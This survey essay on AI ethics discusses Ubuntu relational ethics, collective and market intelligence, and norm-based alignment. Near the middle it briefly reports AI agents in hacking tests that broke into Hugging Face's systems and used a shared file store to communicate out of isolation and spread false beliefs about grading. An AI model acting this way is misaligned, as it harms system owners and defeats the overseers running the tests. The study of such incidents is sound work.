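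Mhlambi had already argued from Ubuntu alone in *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020), a paper for Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy. According to Wright's *Research summary* (2020), Mhlambi treats personhood as a state that people maintain by how they treat their community. They can lose it by damaging social progress, social harmony or human dignity, and can later regain it. A machine would have to meet the same test, and Mhlambi thinks AI systems fail it when they keep people under surveillance, reduce them to data points or leave marginalised communities worse off. He asks governments and developers to stop using individual rationality as the benchmark and to judge AI by how it affects people's relationships with one another.

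It would be alarming if people's rights depended on a status they could lose. Gyekye's distinction avoids this, because an offender who forfeits the moral title would still have rights. Another difficulty concerns Mhlambi's objection that predictive policing analyses people as individuals, cut off from their communities. Police forces can also wrong a man by suspecting him because of his neighbourhood's record, and he would naturally complain that they should have judged him as an individual.

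Dignum wants to change how AI is defined. Russell and Norvig's textbook classifies AI systems by whether they think or act, and whether they do so like humans or rationally. Dignum objects that every category in this scheme describes a single reasoner. She grants that assuming agents are rational gives researchers simple, testable predictions. But people mostly act from habit, convention and relations of power, and an AI system usually can't take into account how its actions change its setting. She wants to add collective reasoning to the scheme, and to add "change, or reaction" to thinking and acting as a third result of AI. Designers would then have to model how a system changes people's behaviour and how that behaviour becomes the system's next input.

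She also borrows a rule from clinical ethics that permits breaching an ethical principle if the breach is more likely than not to enhance communal relationships. Suppose a patient doesn't want her family to know her diagnosis, and a hospital's system predicts that telling them would bring the family together. The rule seems to recommend telling them. Metz's account of rights could block this, since it forbids gravely disrespecting a person's capacity for relationships even for the sake of harmony. But the patient's protection would then come from the right rather than the rule, which on its own would let designers enforce conformity in the name of community.

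### Klara and Adam

In *The Moral Standing of Social Robots*, Jecker, Atuire and Ajei (2022) use two characters from novels to answer the question of whether a robot could be a person.

Klara, in Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun*, is an "artificial friend" bought as a companion for a sick girl named Josie. A scientist plans to have Klara replace Josie if she dies, because he has found nothing inside Josie that a machine couldn't copy. Klara decides that he looked in the wrong place, since what was special about Josie was "inside those who loved her". Jecker and colleagues apply this idea to Klara herself. On their reading of Ubuntu, someone is a person if she performs well in her roles and relationships, gives to her community, and receives love in return. They conclude that Klara is a person because she does all this.

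Adam, the robot in Ian McEwan's *Machines Like Me*, is sentient and rational and can reason about morality, but according to Jecker and colleagues he has no close ties to particular people. They conclude that he is not a person in the African sense, although he would be one for a follower of Kant or a utilitarian. (Readers of the novel may dispute the description, since Adam falls in love with his owner's girlfriend and writes her a great many haiku.)

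They then consider a rescuer who can save either a human or a social robot, but not both. They hold that, other things being equal, both humans and robots should save the human. It is hard to see how this follows from relational qualities alone. Klara has a family that cares about her, and the human in danger might be a friendless stranger. If ties to others made someone a person, Klara would seem to have the better claim. Preferring the stranger requires a further premise, such as that being human matters in itself or that humans belong to a community that robots only join.

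Jecker and colleagues conclude that designers should build social robots with communities in mind, instead of building them to predict and modify behaviour for profit. They also think that people acquire duties to robots as the robots become part of human life.

Their "African sense" of a person is close to Menkiti's. Gyekye gives weight to the reason and moral capacity someone has before being recognised as a person, which would help Adam's case, and Metz asks whether someone *could* commune with others, which Adam might be able to do. Other writers in the same tradition doubt that robots can have such relationships. *Rethinking Remote Work, Automated Technologies, Meaningful Work and the Future of Work* argues that solidarity with a robot would be one-sided, because it can cover for a sick colleague but nobody can return the favour to something that has no interests and never gets tired.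 Dignum, who also relies on Ubuntu, regards AI systems as tools and places all responsibility on the people and organisations around them.

Even Klara is an awkward example, because *The Ubuntu Robot* associates an individualistic culture with robots that keep lonely people company and respond to each person's own wishes. A companion for one child sounds like such a robot. Writers who start from Ubuntu disagree about whether Klara is a person, and they could also disagree about whether anyone should build her.

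### Trust in a program that recommends antibiotics

Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) make a more practical proposal in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*. They object that regulators and companies treat trustworthiness as a property that a system has once it passes the right checks. They see trust as a relationship between people, including those who build the system, that has to grow over time. They propose four principles for developers: communitarianism, respect for others, integrity, and "design publicity", which means telling people why a system works as it does and what values its makers built into it.

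They illustrate the principles with a program that would advise doctors on antibiotics.

1. Patients, doctors, pharmacists and developers meet in workshops to agree on what the program is for. They have to weigh rapid treatment of the patient against the spread of resistant bacteria.
2. Communities and doctors help to decide which data the developers may use. Patients can control later uses of their records without losing anything by refusing.
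3. Doctors and patients help to design the explanations that the program gives, and the developers record why they chose each format.
4. The same groups define success, for example as less inappropriate use of antibiotics with no added delay in treatment. They also watch for side effects, such as doctors who see so many alerts that they start to ignore them.
5. After release, a committee that represents everyone involved reviews regular audits. If an update makes the advice worse, the developers go back to the previous version.

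This is an imagined case, so it provides no evidence that patients would trust the program more or that doctors would prescribe better. Much of it would also be familiar to a developer who had never heard of Ubuntu, since designers have long held workshops with users and good hospitals audit their software. Amugongo and colleagues acknowledge that their principles may overlap with existing ones.

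Amugongo and colleagues depart furthest from ordinary practice in asking for collective informed consent, which requires the community to vet a system and each patient to agree to it. This makes sense for antibiotics, because a patient who takes them unnecessarily helps resistant bacteria spread, so her neighbours have a stake in a decision that doctors usually treat as hers. But Amugongo and colleagues define a community broadly, by shared place, religion, ethnicity or practices of solidarity, and one patient could belong to several communities that disagree.

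### Whether Ubuntu changes the analysis

Some scholars of African thought criticise how AI ethicists use Ubuntu. Afrika Techno Policy's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025), a blog post republished by the University of Cape Town, describes a recurring pattern in which an article lists familiar problems such as bias, surveillance and the exclusion of African voices, then introduces Ubuntu as a source of care, solidarity and harmony. The article does not go on to show that anyone should therefore analyse the problems or run an institution differently. Nyamnjoh, in *Ubuntu in AI Ethics*, a seminar talk, also warns of tokenism, in which a single word stands in for everything Africans might contribute, and wants scholars to use Ubuntu to shift power.

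The criticism applies to some of the work above. Dignum's feedback loop is a useful idea, but control engineers have long modelled feedback. *Beyond the Algorithm* argues that a medical system fails by the standards of Ubuntu if it correctly identifies a patient's risk and recommends the standard treatment but ignores her family obligations, her religion and whether she could keep to the treatment. Any competent doctor would also consider this a failure, because a treatment that the patient can't follow won't work.

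*Beyond a buzzword* also identifies work in which Ubuntu does change the analysis. One example is work on privacy. The usual model gives each person control over her own data and treats her consent as enough to permit its use. But data about one person often reveals something about others. When a woman sends her DNA to an ancestry company, she also discloses facts about her brother, who never consented. Relational accounts therefore treat data as a shared resource that people should govern together, and some authors propose a data commons. Another exception is the work of Mensah and van Wynsberghe (2025), who use African feminism to criticise both patriarchal readings of Ubuntu and the environmental harm that AI companies do to African communities. According to the blog post, even this work says little about procedure.

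Analytic philosophers have their own accounts of what people owe one another, and these may already supply what AI ethicists want from Ubuntu. Stephen Darwall and others study duties that one person owes to another in particular. If a man breaks a promise to his sister, he wrongs her, which gives her a standing to complain that a passer-by doesn't have. T. M. Scanlon holds that people should act on principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Mark Bovens describes accountability as a relation between an actor, who must explain its conduct, and a forum, such as a court or the public, which can question the actor and impose consequences.

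Kwak and Stefflbauer, in *Analytic Relationality and the Relational Ethics of the Global South*, compare these theories with Birhane's work. They value the clear definitions of harm and responsibility that analytic philosophers offer to policymakers. But they find three differences:

- Analytic theories start with separate individuals and then connect them, while Ubuntu treats the self and its relations as inseparable.
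- Analytic theories concentrate on blame after something goes wrong, while relational ethics in the Global South concentrates on caring for a community beforehand.
- Analytic theories presume that everyone has equal standing, although powerful groups have often treated others as inferiors.

The last objection is weak, because Scanlon claims that people *are* moral equals, which is why it is wrong to treat them as inferiors. The contrast between blame and care is one of emphasis. A developer can owe people both care in advance and an explanation afterwards, and Kwak and Stefflbauer themselves note that Scanlon's followers usually assess risks before anyone acts. Scanlon could also recognise the complaints of the brother whose DNA became public and of the neighbours who face resistant bacteria. Most of the design changes these writers request therefore don't depend on any special account of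 the person. A developer could hold workshops, give the people most at risk a say and share control over data because she owes it to each individual concerned.

The difference over where to start is harder to remove. In Scanlon's theory, only individuals can object to a principle, and only on their own behalf. Suppose a translation program leads the young people of a village to stop using the village's language, and each of them is glad of the convenience. The older speakers can object that they have fewer people to talk to, but once they have died, there may be nobody left with a complaint. Mbiti held that a person owes her existence partly to past generations, and Mensah and van Wynsberghe describe a chain of relations that includes ancestors and future generations. Someone who accepts such a view can still say that the program wronged the village, and would have a reason to build it differently.

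## Intelligence as a property of groups, cultures and markets

Collectivists in AI research mostly make a claim about intelligence. They think groups, cultures and markets can do things that no member could do or even understand, and that developers who try to build one very clever machine are copying the wrong thing. This claim is separate from the question about value in the example of the village that stops using its language, which is whether a community can suffer a loss that none of its members suffers.

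*A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI* (Jordan, 2025) makes the fullest case for treating intelligence as a property of groups, cultures and markets. Michael Jordan, a statistician and computer scientist at Inria Paris and the University of California, Berkeley, complains that the field still has the 1950s goal of building "thinking machines" that compete with humans. Human intelligence is partly social in origin, so he thinks a single human mind is a poor baseline, and that researchers who start from it treat the social effects of their work as an afterthought.

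Jordan argues that someone who asks a language model a question is implicitly dealing with the vast number of people whose writing went into it, although she seems to be talking to one person. Where those people agree, the model turns their agreement into useful abstractions, which strengthens the illusion of a person. He thinks comparing the model to a culture is as valid as comparing it to a person, because cultures also store stories, opinions and abstractions, and even have personalities.

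Jordan's main example of collective intelligence is the market. A person who forages for fruit may find none on a given day, but someone who lives near a fruit market can count on finding some, and might open a pastry shop because of it. He adds that markets can last a long time, spread risk and create new roles as people need them, and concludes that they were intelligent even before computers.

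He also describes an experiment in which a mouse learns that one side of a maze has twice as much food as the other. The mouse would get the most food by always choosing the richer side, but real mice choose it only about two-thirds of the time. This habit works better when 30 mice share 20 pieces of food on the left and 10 on the right. If they all go left, each gets two-thirds of a piece and 10 pieces go to waste. If each goes left two-thirds of the time, about 20 mice end up on the left and 10 on the right, and each gets about one piece. A psychologist who tested the mice one at a time, as most AI benchmarks test models, would record the habit as a mistake.

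### Buying from people who know more than you do

In Jordan's most precise example, a buyer can't tell good products from bad ones, but the suppliers know the quality of what they sell. Economists call this an information asymmetry. The buyer can insist on a test, but tests are sometimes wrong, and a supplier with a bad product may gamble on that.

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) provides the mathematics, with a drug regulator in place of the buyer. Suppose a trial costs a company $10 million and passes 5% of useless drugs and 80% of effective ones. If an approved drug earns $100 million, a company that knows its drug is useless can expect only $5 million from a trial, so it won't run one. If an approved drug earns $1 billion, the same company can expect $50 million, so it will. With twenty useless drugs for every effective one, 56% of the approved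 drugs would then be useless. The test is equally accurate in both cases, but the higher profit gives companies a reason to test drugs they know are useless.

Bates and colleagues propose a contract to keep them out.

1. The regulator offers a menu. Each option is a rule that states how much the company may earn for each possible result of the trial.
2. The company chooses an option before it has any results.
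3. The company pays for the trial.
4. The trial produces a result, and the chosen rule sets the most that the company may earn.

To see which rules the regulator can safely offer, divide the permitted earnings by the cost of the trial, C, and call the answer E. The company's expected net profit is then

C × (expected value of E − 1)

A company with a useless drug therefore expects no profit as long as the expected value of E for that drug is at most 1. Statisticians call such a number an e-value. It is calculated from data, is never negative, and has an expected value of at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. Here the hypothesis is that the drug doesn't work. A large e-value is evidence against the hypothesis, because such a number can't often be large if the hypothesis is true. For example, the chance that it reaches 20 would be at most one in twenty.

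So bluffing is unprofitable if every option on the menu is an e-value multiplied by the cost of the trial. If even one option isn't, some company with a useless drug can choose it and expect to make money. The table shows three possible options, assuming that an effective drug passes the easy test 80% of the time and the strict test 56% of the time.

| Option | Chance that a useless drug passes | Permitted earnings after a pass | Expected net profit, useless drug | Expected net profit, effective drug |
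|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy test, low limit | 5% | $200 million | $0 | $150 million |
| Strict test, high limit | 1% | $1 billion | $0 | $550 million |
| Easy test, high limit | 5% | $1 billion | $40 million | $790 million |

The regulator has to leave out the easy test with the high limit, but it has a reason to offer both other options. A company whose drug could never earn more than $200 million wouldn't benefit from the high limit, so it would choose the easy test. A company with a possible blockbuster would accept the strict one. The regulator doesn't need to know which company is which. Bates and colleagues show that such menus do best in the worst case, when the regulator doesn't know how many applicants are bluffing, and that the menu with every such option attracts the most companies with good products.

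They also examine simplified versions of the American rules for approving drugs, assuming a company spends $50 million on trials. If a drug must succeed in two trials, testing a placebo loses money on average, even when approval would bring in $10 billion. If one success in two trials is enough, the expected profit is $444 million.

The contract stops bluffing but not fraud, because the model assumes that a company cannot secretly change the result of its trial. A buyer of AI systems could not rely on this assumption, since a developer might have trained its system on the test questions. The contract may also put off some honest suppliers who dislike risk. *Truthful and Admissible Principal--Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026) describes later work that extends the guarantees to risk-sensitive suppliers and uses their decision to take part as evidence of what they privately believe.

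### Designing the market around the model

Jordan wants engineers to consider who will take the test and why, as well as how accurate it is. He thinks that much of the Internet works badly because its designers ignored such questions. Music streaming services, for instance, have little incentive to pass money on to musicians. He prefers a market that includes a third party, companies that need music for their brands. When a brand uses a song, the musician gets paid at once, and other brands can see how the audience responds. Jordan sits on the board of United Masters, a company that works this way. He reports that it has signed more than 1.5 million musicians, though that figure doesn't show how much they earn.

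Another of his examples is a platform that offers credit, learns from its users' data and sells the data to other companies. Users who dislike the loss of privacy may leave. The platform could promise to add random noise to the data to protect their privacy, but then buyers would pay less for it. How much noise the platform will add depends on how users, buyers and rival platforms respond to one another, so nobody could work it out from the platform's software alone.

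Jordan also thinks that large models need correction from people with local knowledge. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is accurate overall but can be far too confident about unusual proteins that scientists have seldom measured. A laboratory can use its own measurements to correct the program's estimates of uncertainty. A supplier also has less reason to sell a slanted model if it knows that customers will check the model against their own data.

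### A technology like print or prices

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues reach a similar view from the social sciences. Cultural technologies, such as writing and print, let people use information that others have gathered. Social technologies, such as markets and bureaucracies, also reorganise that information so that large numbers of people can coordinate. Farrell and colleagues think large models do both.

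The argument relies on the economist Friedrich Hayek's account of prices. A baker who sees the price of flour rise will use less of it, whether the cause was a drought or a war. The baker can use the price because it leaves out nearly everything about the harvest. Election results and official statistics are also drastic summaries. A language model similarly summarises an enormous body of writing, and an applicant who uses one to write a cover letter is indirectly dealing with thousands of earlier applicants.

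These summaries can do harm by leaving things out. Before the financial crisis of 2008, central banks watched a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market. Market prices may not include the damage that carbon emissions do. Language models tend to be most accurate about what is common in their training data, so an applicant with an unusual career may get a worse letter from one.

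Farrell and colleagues go further than Jordan in claiming that large models are not intelligent agents and making them bigger won't turn them into agents. They also concede an important point to individualists, that cultural technologies would have nothing to pass on without people's individual abilities to perceive a changing world, revise their beliefs about it and invent new goals. On this view, culture greatly extends what individuals can do, but much of the intelligence is still theirs.

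### Whether the next gains will be social

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that each earlier leap in intelligence came from a new kind of social unit, without any upgrade to individual brains. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew. Language let knowledge accumulate across generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate over longer periods than any participant could. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand their role in the wider economy, and Evans and colleagues describe the system as "functionally more intelligent than he was".

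They expect the next leap in intelligence to come from mixed groups of people and AI agents. An agent with a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy part of the work and then combine the results. They think policies designed to prevent a single godlike machine may be aimed at something that will never exist.

The history is weaker evidence than has been suggested. Other animals live in groups without developing writing, so differences between individual brains must matter too. People also had to cooperate because nobody could enlarge a brain or copy an expert. Developers can give a machine more computing power and run as many copies as they can afford, so machine intelligence may not have to develop the same way.

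Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, offer a more exact way to think about it. Their model keeps the definition of intelligence that Legg had earlier proposed with Hutter, but treats the organisation, not the single agent, as the unit that matters for the economy. Suppose a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, a writer scores the reverse, and every product needs both skills. Imas and colleagues combine the two scores with a harmonic mean, which stays low if either score is low:

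2/(1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8

Each therefore has a competence of 1.8 alone. As a pair, they average 5 at both skills, which gives a competence of 5. Imas and colleagues call this mosaic intelligence. They also add a coordinator who scores only 1 at each skill. She would come last in any test of individuals and earn 0.70 alone, but she earns 2.41 in a firm because she lets a larger team work well together.

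Copies of one AI model can't form a mosaic like this, because they have the same strengths and weaknesses. They also currently coordinate badly. According to studies that Imas and colleagues cite, teams of language-model agents fail on 41% to 87% of tasks, and adding agents lowers performance on step-by-step planning by 39% to 70%. Adding agents also brings about half the gain of letting one agent reason for longer. Noam Brown of OpenAI attributes less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs to coordination among agents. These figures are evidence against the idea that the next gains will be social, though Evans and colleagues could answer that developers have used almost none of what social scientists know about organising groups.

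In Imas and colleagues' model, if AI coordination improves past a certain threshold, a bigger firm always produces more per worker, and in a large enough market one giant AI firm supplies everything. They stress that this follows from their assumptions and is not a forecast. The firm's workers would be copies of one model with the same objective. Evans and colleagues could call the firm a society, but it would look a lot like the single machine they don't expect to exist.

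### Individuals inside the market

Jordan calls his view collectivist, but his explanations start with individuals, as methodological individualism requires. The contract works because each supplier has its own knowledge and chooses what is best for itself. Even the mice fit this pattern, because once the others have spread out, no mouse can expect more food by changing sides.

Jordan can accept this and still be a collectivist about where intelligence resides, just as Hutchins could describe what each sailor did and still credit the whole computation to the team. Accepting it is a problem only for someone who thinks groups have powers that no account of their members could explain.

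A relational critic has a better complaint, which is that markets change what their participants want. Jordan says that people's goals are "to be understood and respected, not designed", as if they had those goals before they entered the market. But a music service may change what its listeners like, and then the designer has to decide whether to respect their old tastes or their new ones. Jordan acknowledges that learning, data and preferences all affect one another, but he still has to specify what each participant wants in order to predict how a market will behave.

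It is also unclear in what sense a market is intelligent. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and a fruit market has no goal of its own. A market in stolen phones may match buyers with sellers as efficiently as a fruit market does. Jordan says that social intelligence can be "naturally aligned with human welfare", but he also calls many Internet markets defective. If some markets serve people badly, somebody has to judge them by an outside standard, such as how well the people they affect are doing.

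### A corpus has no members

Zhao, Li and Zhang (2026), in *A Practice Auditing Framework for Large Language Model Use*, agree that language models compress collective experience, but deny that this makes them collective subjects. Members of a scientific community have disputes, interests and responsibility for their claims. When the community changes its position, it is often because one side has won an argument or gained power. A language model can defend a position in one answer and attack it in the next because a user asked it to, without any dispute among members.

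The objection doesn't refute Jordan's comparison with a culture, since a culture can also contain contradictory proverbs, and its members never meet to decide between them. But the living members of a culture can argue about it and change it, while the people whose writing is in a training corpus can't answer one another there, and many don't know their writing is in it.

In *AI as Social Technology*, a 2026 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi reply that a language model creates social relations between its users and the people who wrote its training texts. With the right access, researchers can trace connections from an answer to particular texts and their authors. Users may think they are dealing only with a machine, but Farrell and Shalizi say such illusions are common in modern life. A supermarket customer, for instance, rarely thinks about the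 farmers who grew the food.

This is a good reason to ask what AI companies owe to writers, but it doesn't show that the writers and the model together form a group that thinks. An anthology also connects readers with authors without forming such a group. The model depends causally on the people who wrote its training texts, but it would still give the same answers if they all stopped writing tomorrow. Burge might add that the model's words mean what they do only because a community uses them in certain ways, but that is equally true of any individual speaker.

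A language model can also come from a culture and still act as one agent, just as people absorb most of their ideas from others and still act for themselves. Developers now connect language models to computers and give them tasks, so the models can act in ways that the library catalogues Farrell and colleagues compared them to cannot. Imas and colleagues describe how about 700 AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during tests of the agents' hacking skills in July 2026.

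Farrell and colleagues could reply that the agent in such a case is the larger system of model, tools and instructions, and that the model by itself is still a summary of what people have written. This would also explain how James Evans could co-write both the 2025 paper, which denies that models are agents, and the 2026 paper, which describes agents that copy themselves and delegate work. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) offers a different reply, that these systems only appear to pursue goals, though Hugging Face would have had to repair its own systems whichever reply is right.

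However, the incident only partly supports the single-agent view. The developers had meant to isolate about 1,200 agents from one another, but the agents found a shared store of files and used it as a message board, where they spread false beliefs about how they would be graded on the test. Testing one of these agents alone could not have revealed this.

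## Alignment to shared norms, roles and institutions

Most alignment researchers still look for values in individuals' choices. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on value alignment and finds that most never define values and instead use preferences as a stand-in. The sample was collected by following citations from four well-known articles on training models with human feedback, so it probably overstates how common this is across the field.

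Some researchers want to align AI with something other than preferences, such as the norms people enforce on one another, the standards of a role, or the agreements people would accept. These are all forms of norm-based alignment, but they can require different behaviour, and few have been built as working systems.

### Living together without agreeing

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, an assumption they find in much alignment research. It holds that rational agents with enough time, information and reasoning ability, and without bias or coercion, would end up with a single correct set of beliefs, values or plans. Coherent extrapolated volition relies on a similar assumption, because the AI would act where people's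 idealised wishes agree.

Leibo and colleagues compare the convergence axiom to Euclid's assumption about parallel lines. Keeping Euclid's assumption gives the geometry of a flat plane, and replacing it gives the geometry of curved surfaces. Both geometries are consistent, and which one is useful depends on the surface. Similarly, theorists can build a theory of alignment with or without convergence, and should ask which suits the societies where people will use AI.

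They think that a theory without convergence suits them better. People disagree about whether fairness means equal shares, help for the neediest, rewards for effort or respect for rank, and some disagreements persist however much education and information people get. Yet people who disagree manage to live together, because they have courts, legislatures, property rules and traffic laws. A driver doesn't need to share other drivers' values to stop at a red light. Leibo and colleagues would therefore replace the question "How do we align AI with human values?" with "How can we live together?" They propose four principles for designing AI systems:

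- Contextual grounding means giving a system the information about its surroundings that a person would have. A chatbot that can't tell a quiet library from a lively casino has to be bland enough for the library.
- Community customization lets the people who use a system shape its norms, within limits set by the wider society. An assistant for comedy writers could make a mildly offensive joke that would be unacceptable from a company's technical-support assistant, even if both ran on the same model.
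- Continual adaptation means that a system goes on learning from approval and disapproval after its release. If the members of a patients' forum came to dislike the word "sufferer", for instance, their assistant should learn this from their complaints.
- Polycentric governance divides decisions among several authorities. With a bank's chatbot, the customer might choose the tone, the bank might decide which products it discusses, the model's developer might forbid help with fraud, and a regulator might require it to disclose fees.

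Leibo and colleagues argue for this design but don't report building it. The closest evidence comes from simulations by Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues, who in 2023 gave agents a component that learned, from watching whom the others punished, which behaviour the group approved of. The agents also had a built-in motive to punish in line with the group. Shared norms emerged, and under some conditions they helped the group cooperate.

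The four principles don't settle which authority prevails when authorities disagree. Leibo and colleagues mention a baker who refuses on religious grounds to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. A program that takes the bakery's orders must either accept this one or turn it down. Leibo and colleagues would leave such disputes to courts and legislatures, whose decisions people often accept because they accept the process. This helps only where a court has jurisdiction and can act in time. They also suggest that the company behind the underlying model maintain "fundamental safety guardrails", which would let that company decide which norms are fundamental for everyone else.

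### Silly rules

Suppose a newcomer to a hospital ward gets a sharp look for interrupting a nurse counting out drugs, and another for saying that the night is quiet, which many hospital staff think is bad luck. The rule against interrupting prevents overdoses, but the one against saying "quiet" is what Dylan Hadfield-Menell, McKane Andrus and Gillian Hadfield (2019) called a silly rule, one with no discernible direct effect on anyone's welfare.

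A program that learned the ward's norms from people's reactions might not be able to tell these rules apart, because the staff enforce both in the same way. Leibo and colleagues think people have the same difficulty with the rules of their own culture, because people learn many useful practices without learning why those practices work.

Silly rules may also be useful. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors argued that these rules let people see, without giving up much, whether others still enforce rules at all. In 2022, Raphael Köster and colleagues found another benefit in a simulation of agents that forage for berries.

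1. One kind of berry was poisonous, but its effects came late, so the agents had trouble learning what had harmed them.
2. When the researchers made eating this berry a taboo, which other agents could punish, the agents learned to avoid it better.
3. When the researchers added a taboo on a harmless berry, the group did better still, because the extra rule gave the agents more practice at enforcement.

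A program on the ward might therefore do well to respect the rule about "quiet" too. But staff might give the same sharp look to a junior nurse who questions a surgeon's mistake. People's reactions show which rules they enforce, but may not show whether a rule is important, silly or harmful.

The berry experiment also counts against Leibo and colleagues' most radical claim. They say that standards of evidence are cultural norms like any others, and that nobody should assume convergence on any kind of question, including questions of fact. But Köster and colleagues could call one taboo silly only because they knew which berry was poisonous, and agents that ate it would have fallen ill whatever their standards of evidence. Leibo and colleagues themselves later distinguish between disagreements that better information might resolve and clashes between ways of life.

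### The case for a shared moral truth

Suppose a program learned its norms in a slave-holding society and helped recapture people who escaped. It would have behaved appropriately by its users' standards. Leibo and colleagues could reply that the enslaved people were also a community, with norms that the program ignored. But the surrounding society gave those norms no weight, so the reply needs a reason why it should have. The simplest reason is that slavery was wrong whatever the society thought. This also makes sense of the abolitionists' argument that their neighbours had made a moral mistake.

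A shared moral truth would be an attractive target for AI, because no faction would have invented it. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) lists three routes to alignment. In one, an AI comes to share people's values by discovering the same moral values they have. Another is a social contract that benefits both people and AI systems. Leibo and colleagues recognise the appeal of a shared moral truth, but answer that moral disagreement has lasted throughout history despite intellectual progress.

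That evidence is weaker than it looks, because nobody has observed people under the ideal conditions that the axiom describes. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that non-religious ethics was at a very early stage, so nobody could yet predict whether people would come to agree about it, as they do in mathematics.

A more serious difficulty is recognising the truth. If an AI announced a surprising moral discovery, its developers would have only their existing moral views to judge it by. An AI could also discover a moral truth without being moved to act on it, if intelligence is only a means to whatever ends an agent has.

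*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) uses the distinction between a standard of rightness, which specifies what makes an action right, and a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing what to do. Someone who believes in moral truth could still want AI systems to follow negotiated rules, because she thinks that machines trying to apply the truth directly would make worse mistakes. She would still believe that a rule might be wrong even if everyone had agreed to it.

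### What makes a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to meet the normative standards of their social roles. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose chatbot should behave as a good assistant would. They argue that individual preferences are a poor target for alignment because they change, conflict across settings and adapt to bad circumstances. Preferences can also depend on other people. A parent who wants her child to be happy, for example, is considering more than her own good.

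They also argue that developers already train chatbots on role norms without describing it that way. Companies ask raters how well an answer follows the user's instructions, or whether it is harmful. Someone who hates musicals can still recognise an accurate summary of one. On this account, a rating is evidence about what makes a good answer, and the reward model learns an approximation of that standard. This account fits the instructions raters get better than it fits what they do. OpenAI's contractors often disagreed with one another, so either the standard was vague or their own tastes affected the scores.

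Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a good assistant doesn't assume that what someone wanted in one situation is what she wants in another. If it scheduled hospital shifts, it would ask a nurse who always volunteers to work at Christmas whether she still wants to, now that her colleague with small children has left. If she had to choose between a promotion and a job near her parents, the assistant would help her understand the choice without pretending to know which was better. It would also allow for her values to change, and refuse to help her harm somebody else.

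A system could learn such standards from people's judgements about good assistance or from written principles. The AI company Anthropic uses written principles in a method called Constitutional AI. The model criticises and revises its own answers using a list of principles, and developers train it on the revised answers. An AI system then judges further answers by the same principles, and developers use its judgements to train a reward model. Parts of this proposal are therefore already in use, although an assistant that handles hard choices and changing values well remains an ideal.

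Roles can be unjust too. Many employers in 1950 would have expected a good secretary to put up with mistreatment. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its standards, and they favour standards that developers could justify to each person on grounds nobody could reasonably reject. If most users said they would enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, a vote would approve it, but the stories' writers could reasonably object. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might therefore have a veto.

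If people can't agree, each group can often run its own system. This doesn't work when one group's system harms outsiders. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can only hope that people will then negotiate at least minimal safety standards.

Their proposal relies on two kinds of norms. The first are the rules that people actually enforce, which a program can learn by watching but which may be unjust. The second are the rules that people would accept in a fair negotiation. These exclude more injustice, but a program has to work them out because it can't observe them.

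### Filling the gaps in an instruction

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, who works on law and economics, compare a machine's reward function to an employment contract. Economists have long known that no contract can cover everything. The parties can't foresee every situation, writing more clauses costs money, and a court may be unable to check whether a condition was met. If an employer pays only for what she can measure, workers may also neglect the rest.

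Suppose an employer pays someone to carry boxes across a room, and a vase is in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around it. He understands his instructions to include many unstated terms, which he knows from the customs and laws of his society. A robot rewarded only for delivering boxes has no reason to avoid the vase. Its designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but the robot would still have no reason to avoid a sleeping dog or anything else the designer hadn't foreseen.

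Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that designers should not expect to write a complete reward function, and should instead build machines that fill the gaps as people do, by predicting what the community would allow or condemn. Such a machine would aim to follow an instruction as a reasonable member of the community would understand it. The paper offers an analogy and a research agenda but does not present a working machine.

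Ninell Oldenburg and Tan Zhi-Xuan (2024) tested one way a machine might learn unstated rules. Their simulated agents assume that others pursue their own desires while following some shared rules. If everyone walks around a lawn even though cutting across would be quicker, the desire to save time can't explain the detour, so there is probably a rule against crossing. The agents quickly learned norms for managing shared resources by watching others follow and break them. But the simulated worlds were small, and the researchers had specified in advance what kinds of rules could exist.

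The analogy with employment also has a limit. A worker has reason to avoid breaking the vase because he may feel ashamed or lose his job. A robot that predicts perfectly what people would condemn still needs a reason to avoid doing it, and its designers would have to build that reason into its training.

### What people would agree to

Contractualists in moral philosophy hold that people should live by rules they could all agree to under suitable conditions. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, apply this idea to machines with limited time and computing power. Ideally, everyone affected by a decision would meet and negotiate. Since that is rarely possible, an AI system should estimate what they would agree to, choosing among methods that take less time and computing power.

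- It can bring people together to negotiate, as a citizens' assembly does. This is slow, but may be worthwhile for a new kind of decision that affects many people.
- It can simulate the negotiation, using what it knows about each person's interests.
- It can ask what would happen if everyone did the same. A program that books tables at four restaurants and cancels three of them does little damage alone, but restaurants couldn't operate if every customer's program did it.
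- It can apply a rule or precedent from an earlier agreement. This costs least, but works badly in cases that the people who made the rule never considered.

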